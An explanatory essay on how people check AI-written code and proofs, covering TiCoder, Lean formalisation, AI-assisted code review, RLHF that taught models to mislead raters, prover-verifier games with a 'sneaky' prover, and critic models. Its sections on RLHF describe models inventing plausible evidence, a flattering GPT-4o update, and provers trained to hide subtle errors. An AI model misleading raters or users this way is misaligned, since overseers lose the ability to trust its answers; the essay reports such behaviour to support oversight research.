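Sometimes users have not yet decided exactly what a program should do. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find the shared elements from two lists". The request doesn't specify whether a number that appears twice in both lists should appear once or twice in the result, so two programs that differ on this could both seem right. A test pairs an input with an expected output, which the user can confirm or reject to settle the question.

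Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that asks users about such tests:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. The system runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail.
4. The user says whether the test should pass, and the system removes the programs that disagree.

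The system scores each test by dividing the size of the smaller group by that of the larger. If one program passes and two fail, the score is 1/2. If all three pass, the score is 0, because the test can't help the user choose between them.

In one study, 15 programmers each used three assistants on three different tasks. Each task had five suggestions, one of them correct, and participants had to say whether any suggestion was correct and, if so, which one. The ordinary assistant showed all five at once. The other two assistants were versions of TiCoder. With one, participants first confirmed or rejected two tests, and with the other, they supplied the correct output for each test.

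| | Ordinary assistant | Confirm or reject tests | Supply the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0 to 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The increase from 40% to 84% was the only significant difference in accuracy, and no difference in time was significant. Fifteen people using an assistant once each cannot produce a raw score of 84%, so the percentages are presumably estimates from the statistical model.

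The study does not report separately how often people accepted wrong code or rejected the right program. Part of the gain came from the study's design, because the researchers chose tests that removed one or two wrong suggestions. People who answered the tests correctly then had only three or four left to judge.

When a user answers a test incorrectly, TiCoder can discard the correct program. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown this output confirmed it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3, so TiCoder removed the correct program from their options. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip tests they are unsure about.

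The contrast could also mean that people confirmed the 0 because it was already on the screen, and might have confirmed a wrong 3 too. But on another task, where both tests had wrong outputs, everyone asked to confirm or reject the outputs rejected them.

The team also simulated users who always answered correctly. On one set of short programming problems, a version of GPT-4 got 67% right at the first attempt without tests, 82% after the simulated user answered one test and 84% after five. Most of the gain came from the first test, which suggests that users may not need to answer many. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are an upper limit.

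### What a passing test leaves open

Suppose a program should return the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, breaking ties alphabetically, but it breaks ties by returning whichever pair appears first. It gives the right answer for "banana", where "an" and "na" both occur twice, because "an" comes first both in the word and in the alphabet. But in "zazaz", where "za" and "az" both occur twice, it returns "za" when it should return "az".

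If a program fails a correct test, the program is wrong. Passing a test proves only that the program gave the expected output for that input. Passing more tests can make an error less likely but can't rule one out, because no finite set of tests covers every possible input string. A maze path, by contrast, can confirm that there is an exit but can't rule one out.

A passing test also doesn't show that the expected output is what the user wanted. If the same AI writes the program and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both, such as expecting the output "za" for the input "zazaz". TiCoder reduces this risk by asking the user to approve the tests. Testing the output doesn't show whether the program is secure or fast, or whether it will damage other parts of a larger system.

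### Proofs that software can check

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Its writer states a claim and the argument for it in a precise language, and software called a proof assistant checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. In Lean, one such assistant, writers mark gaps with the word "sorry", so readers can search for unfinished steps.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A programmer might ask for a proof that the letter-pair program always returns a pair that occurs at least as often as any other. The program that returns "za" for "zazaz" meets this condition for every string, so the proof could be correct even though the program breaks the rule about ties, which the formal statement left out. Reading the statement usually takes far less time than checking the proof, but the reader has to understand the formal language and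 the definitions behind each term.

OpenAI has published formal proofs of this kind for new mathematical results. In August 2026, it released solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the solutions also formalised each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Readers therefore did not have to trust the model's steps, but someone still had to confirm that its formal statements matched the original problems.

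Even a valid proof of the right statement may not be new, and Lean does not check whether it uses earlier ideas without proper citation. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of about three hours of intensive computing. Many proofs came with Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors, and promised to correct them quickly.

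Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. (The 719 in the title is the number left after the removals.) The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Lean would reject a step made invalid by a sign error, so the faulty argument presumably had no complete formal proof.

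Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results have a formalisation. Specialists have to check the rest by reading the arguments. Selecting results from thousands of attempts makes this reading more important, because a wrong proof that looks convincing is more likely to be selected than one with an obvious gap.

Formalising a proof can take less time than finding it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. The article also notes that mathematicians have questioned whether such solutions are clear enough for others to understand and build on. A formal proof lets mathematicians accept a result, but they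 may still not know why it is true.

### When there is more to review than people can read

Most software has no formal proof, so companies rely on tests and on people who review each other's changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this review changed when a software company set out to double its developers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

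The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer proposed 44.3 changes in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. The company's total number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of all changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
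| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

If the before and after figures in the table cover the same periods as the rise in output, people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median size of a change also rose, from 35 to 61 lines.

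The reviewers' behaviour fits the cost-benefit account of checking. But the records can't show how closely they read the code, because a reviewer may approve without comment after a careful check or after none at all.

The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers caution that these measures miss some defects and problems that make code harder to maintain. The company also had unusually good conditions for using AI, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the size of the effect on output is uncertain.

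When the researchers compared changes by the same developer in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval or rejection. The fall in human review seems to reflect the total amount of work more than reviewers habitually approving AI code with little checking.

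*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI-related GitHub repositories and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have come from a few people who submitted many changes rather than from AI authorship itself.

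## Training models to write checkable solutions and point out errors

Reviewers who can't keep up with what AI systems write need answers that take less effort to check. Layouts and tests can help, and developers can also train a model to write checkable solutions or train a second model to point out errors. Ordinary training doesn't reliably teach either skill, because it rewards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of wrong ones.

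### What approval rewards

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings.

Let a be the model's accuracy, c the share of right answers that raters approve, and o the share of wrong answers they approve. Then

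approval = a × c + (1 − a) × o

Raising accuracy (a) by one point adds c − o points to approval, where c and o are the shares of right and wrong answers that raters approve, and c − o is the raters' discrimination. Raising o by one point adds 1 − a points. In a hypothetical case, a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so its approval is 60%. Raising accuracy by ten points would bring approval to 64%. Making wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 50% of them would bring it to 65%.

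If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, training gives a model no extra reward for being right. It also rewards the model for making right answers easier to recognise, which is useful, but it rewards extra approval of wrong answers just as much.

### An experiment on raters' errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem.

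For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For the programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

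The researchers then compared the models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge the story answers and could consult the story. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge the programs and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF | Mistaken judgements, before and after RLHF | Change in approval |
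|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from judged arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Story questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The first column of results covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model's accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, so most of the additional answers that raters approved were wrong. For the programs, the figures imply that raters approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 and hardly any more correct ones. In the first row, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

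The raters seemed to try at least as hard on the programs written after RLHF, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read, so raters had to rely on their tests, and wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its structure was clear enough for raters to locate the error. On the story questions, the trained models argued more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. One rater accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics the model had made up.

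As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### Doubts about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward was more flawed than the original paper had disclosed. The training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its average length. They estimated that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were given none of the story, so they had almost no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. By the formula above, a model trained on their scores would therefore get almost no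 extra reward for being right.

Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer base model and some other changes, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the tests with people. They found that the programming task had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters often lack information too.

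The human results still show that arguments trained to satisfy an uninformed judge can mislead people who have the story in front of them, but not how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Zhu and colleagues found that raters were less able to spot some wrong answers after preference training, but this is also weak evidence.

A clearer case comes from a product in use. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users, which differs from the judgements of paid raters.

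### A game between provers and a verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write solutions that are easy to check, a quality they call legibility. They first showed that rewarding only right answers makes solutions less legible. A model trained this way on primary-school word problems became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging those from less heavily trained models.

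The alternative is a game between a large model, the prover, and a small one, the verifier. The verifier used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training as the prover. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones. It trains on equal numbers of each, written by the original prover and by the provers from earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes solutions to a separate set of problems. A prompt randomly assigns it one of two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. As the deceptive prover, which Kirchner and colleagues call "sneaky", it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

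Both models then return to their starting state. The next verifier trains on examples that include the latest deceptive solutions, so it learns to resist the tricks that fooled the previous verifier. The deceptive prover then has to find new tricks.

A solution's reward depends on how its score compares with the average for other attempts at the same problem in the same role. The table shows the rewards for four hypothetical solutions.

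| Solution | Verifier's score, compared with the average | Reward for the helpful prover | Reward for the deceptive prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and very convincing | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong and fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and very unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier than for a wrong one that is fairly convincing. Kirchner and colleagues found that this worked better than putting correctness first. With correctness first, the two provers seemed to develop different writing styles early in training. A verifier can then tell correct solutions from wrong ones by recognising which prover wrote them, without learning to check the reasoning.

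In an ideal version of the game, the result resembles a certificate. The verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions, which are all correct (completeness), and rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write (soundness). Soundness holds because, if the verifier gave a wrong solution any credit, the deceptive prover could earn more by switching to it, so the game would not yet have settled. Real models only approximate this, because training never finds every way to fool the verifier.

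Deceptive provers needed more and more training to fool each new verifier, and their errors became subtler. In one solution from late in training, the prover calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a $50 gallon covers 400. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons when three would be enough. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that error, and two flatmates pay $100 each instead of $75.

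Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were correct. With enough training, the prover's accuracy could fall below 20%.

### The test with hurried people

In the main test, 75 people had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was right. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions from the original model, the model trained only for right answers, and the helpful prover at different rounds. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgements.

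People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds progressed. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. Training against a small model made solutions easier for people to check, even though no people took part in the training.

However, the wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. The evidence about deliberate deception comes from an earlier pilot study with ten people, who had a minute to judge each solution. They judged deceptive solutions less accurately in later rounds, but they had seen the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call this study potentially flawed. There is good evidence that people found it easier to judge solutions from a model trained to give correct ones, but not that they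 became harder to deceive.

The more legible solutions were also less accurate than those from training for right answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. The game improved accuracy only half as much. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for right answers alone.

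A loss of this size could cancel the benefit of easier checking. The table combines these two accuracies with invented acceptance rates and an assumed 70% accuracy for people who reject an answer and solve the problem themselves.

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Joint accuracy | Answers the person rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate model, hard to check | 80% | 40% | 83.6% | 28% |
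| 60% accurate model, easy to check | 90% | 10% | 83.4% | 42% |

With the checkable model, the person is twice as good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, but the final answers are no more accurate and the person has to solve 50% more problems.

### Solving first, rewriting afterwards

The legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write checkable solutions, may arise because the model works out its answer in the same text that readers check. Pressure to keep that text simple can then interfere with the reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and a second to make the solution readable.

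Kim and Lee built a system of this kind. They first trained a solver only to get right answers, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's solutions while keeping its final answers. They call this "faithfulness", though a rewrite can keep the answer without describing how the solver reached it. As in the original game, the translator also played a deceptive role, arguing for wrong answers, and a small verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

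| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 word problems |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee had models check the solutions but ran no experiment with people, though they report that the rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured. The deceptive translator also needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong solutions. This suggests that the verifier had improved, but it is weaker evidence than Kirchner's test with people.

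The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the advantage. In Kim and Lee's version of that game, the prover could not reason before writing its solution, and they acknowledge this may be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also used Llama 2, a 2023 model that was weak at mathematics even after training, so the solver had fairly simple reasoning to translate. A stronger solver might use an approach that is hard to simplify without leaving out an essential step.

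Because the translator keeps the solver's answer, it has to write a solution for a wrong answer 43% of the time on this test. In the ideal version of the game, it gets a higher reward when the verifier accepts these solutions too, so the only protection is a verifier that can't be fooled. Without such a verifier, a human reader might get a clear, orderly argument for a wrong answer.

### Critiques that point to a suspected error

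A critique is an explanation that gives reasons to doubt an answer, ideally by pointing to a particular mistake. In the train fare example, a critique might be that step 4 charges the booking fee for 9 tickets when the group needs 12, which the reader can confirm by comparing two numbers. Another might be the false claim that children are exempt from the fee. The reader would have to reread the question to check this, and someone who believed it without checking would reject a correct calculation.

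Suppose an AI writes 100 programs, 20 of them wrong. A critic finds a real flaw in 15 of the wrong ones and invents a flaw in 24 of the right ones.

| What the reader does | Programs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Accepts every program | 80 |
| Rejects every program the critic flags | 71 |
| Checks each reported flaw and ignores the invented ones | 95 |

The same critic raises accuracy by 15 points if the reader checks its claims and lowers it by 9 points if the reader doesn't. A reader who checks them still misses five errors, because a program can be wrong even when the critic points out no errors in it.

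In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. This training could have taught it to write convincing but false criticism. To make that less likely, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The programmers who rated the critiques therefore knew about at least one real bug and could check whether each critique had found it.

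The critic found many more of the inserted bugs than programmers who reviewed the code without help. These programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human-written ones in 63% of comparisons. The researchers also compared reviews by programmers who started from the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them.

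| Reviewer | Thoroughness in finding serious problems | Invented or trivial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| Critic alone | Higher | Most |
| Programmer and critic | About the same as the critic alone | In between |

The programmers removed some of the critic's false claims without losing many of its real findings, as a checkable explanation should allow. But programmers working with the critic still reported more false or trivial problems than those working alone.

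These comparisons also used only code known to contain bugs, so they can't show how often a critic would persuade people to reject code that works, which is the main risk of an invented flaw. Another test used ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critic seems to have found problems that people missed, although weak criticism may have persuaded some reviewers.

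Later models may make better critics, but a model that is good at finding bugs can still report many that don't exist. Cihan and İçöz (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, asked models whether 492 pieces of code were correct. GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. Both models are now old, and the study had no human participants. The company records that He and colleagues studied don't show whether the AI's review comments helped people find errors.

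### Debates with quotations

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. This format resembles the two-sided explanations that made Palod's participants more cautious, but it can also give each model an incentive to find the specific evidence that undermines the other's case. For example, if one model quoted only the first half of the professor's statement about windmills, the other could quote the second half, which the meme left out.

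The best-known human debate experiments use questions about a story that the judge hasn't read. The debaters have read it and can quote from it, and software can check that the quotations are real. This prevents the invented quotations that misled some of Wen's raters, but debaters can still quote selectively.

Kirchner and colleagues summarise mixed results on debate. A 2022 experiment found that debates did not make judges with limited time more accurate. A 2023 experiment found that judges did better with debates than with a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. A 2024 study found that models optimised to persuade the judge helped non-expert human judges reach the right answer.

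Debate may work in this setting because the debaters' main advantage is access to the text, and they can show the judge the relevant part in a short quotation. In a hard mathematics problem, the judge can already see everything but may not be able to follow it. A debater can point to a doubtful step, as a critic does, but the judge still has to know whether the step is valid. McAleese and colleagues call the story questions a "toy setting" and argue that researchers need to test such methods on more realistic tasks.

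### From word problems to expert work

Kirchner's experiment is the best evidence that training against a small model can help people, but it used a single set of primary-school problems. Most adults could solve these with a little more time, so checking was hard because people had only 45 seconds. An expert reviewing a research proof or a large program may have days, but may face an error that remains hard to see however long they look.

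A solution that is easy to skim doesn't necessarily help with such errors. Short, familiar steps may suit both the small verifier and the hurried reader, whereas an expert may need an explanation of why an unusual step is valid. An expert might also be able to follow a solution that a hurried reader can't, in which case the model has lost accuracy without helping the expert. Separate translators could avoid this by writing different versions of the same solution for different readers, but Kim and Lee did not test that.

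The size of the verifier is another problem. The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not get better at resisting deception. Better settings might have fixed both failures. If the failures reflect real limits, developers will need larger verifiers for stronger provers, and those verifiers may accept steps that no person can follow.

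Both versions of the game also need problems with known answers, because the training has to reward right solutions and penalise wrong ones. However, people most need help with questions that nobody has answered yet. Developers could train a model on solved problems and hope that its solutions to unsolved ones are just as easy to check, but neither Kirchner's team nor Kim and Lee tested whether the effect of the training carries over to another subject or to much harder problems. In mathematics, a proof assistant can do much of the checking, but a doctor reviewing a diagnosis or a lawyer reviewing a contract has no equivalent.
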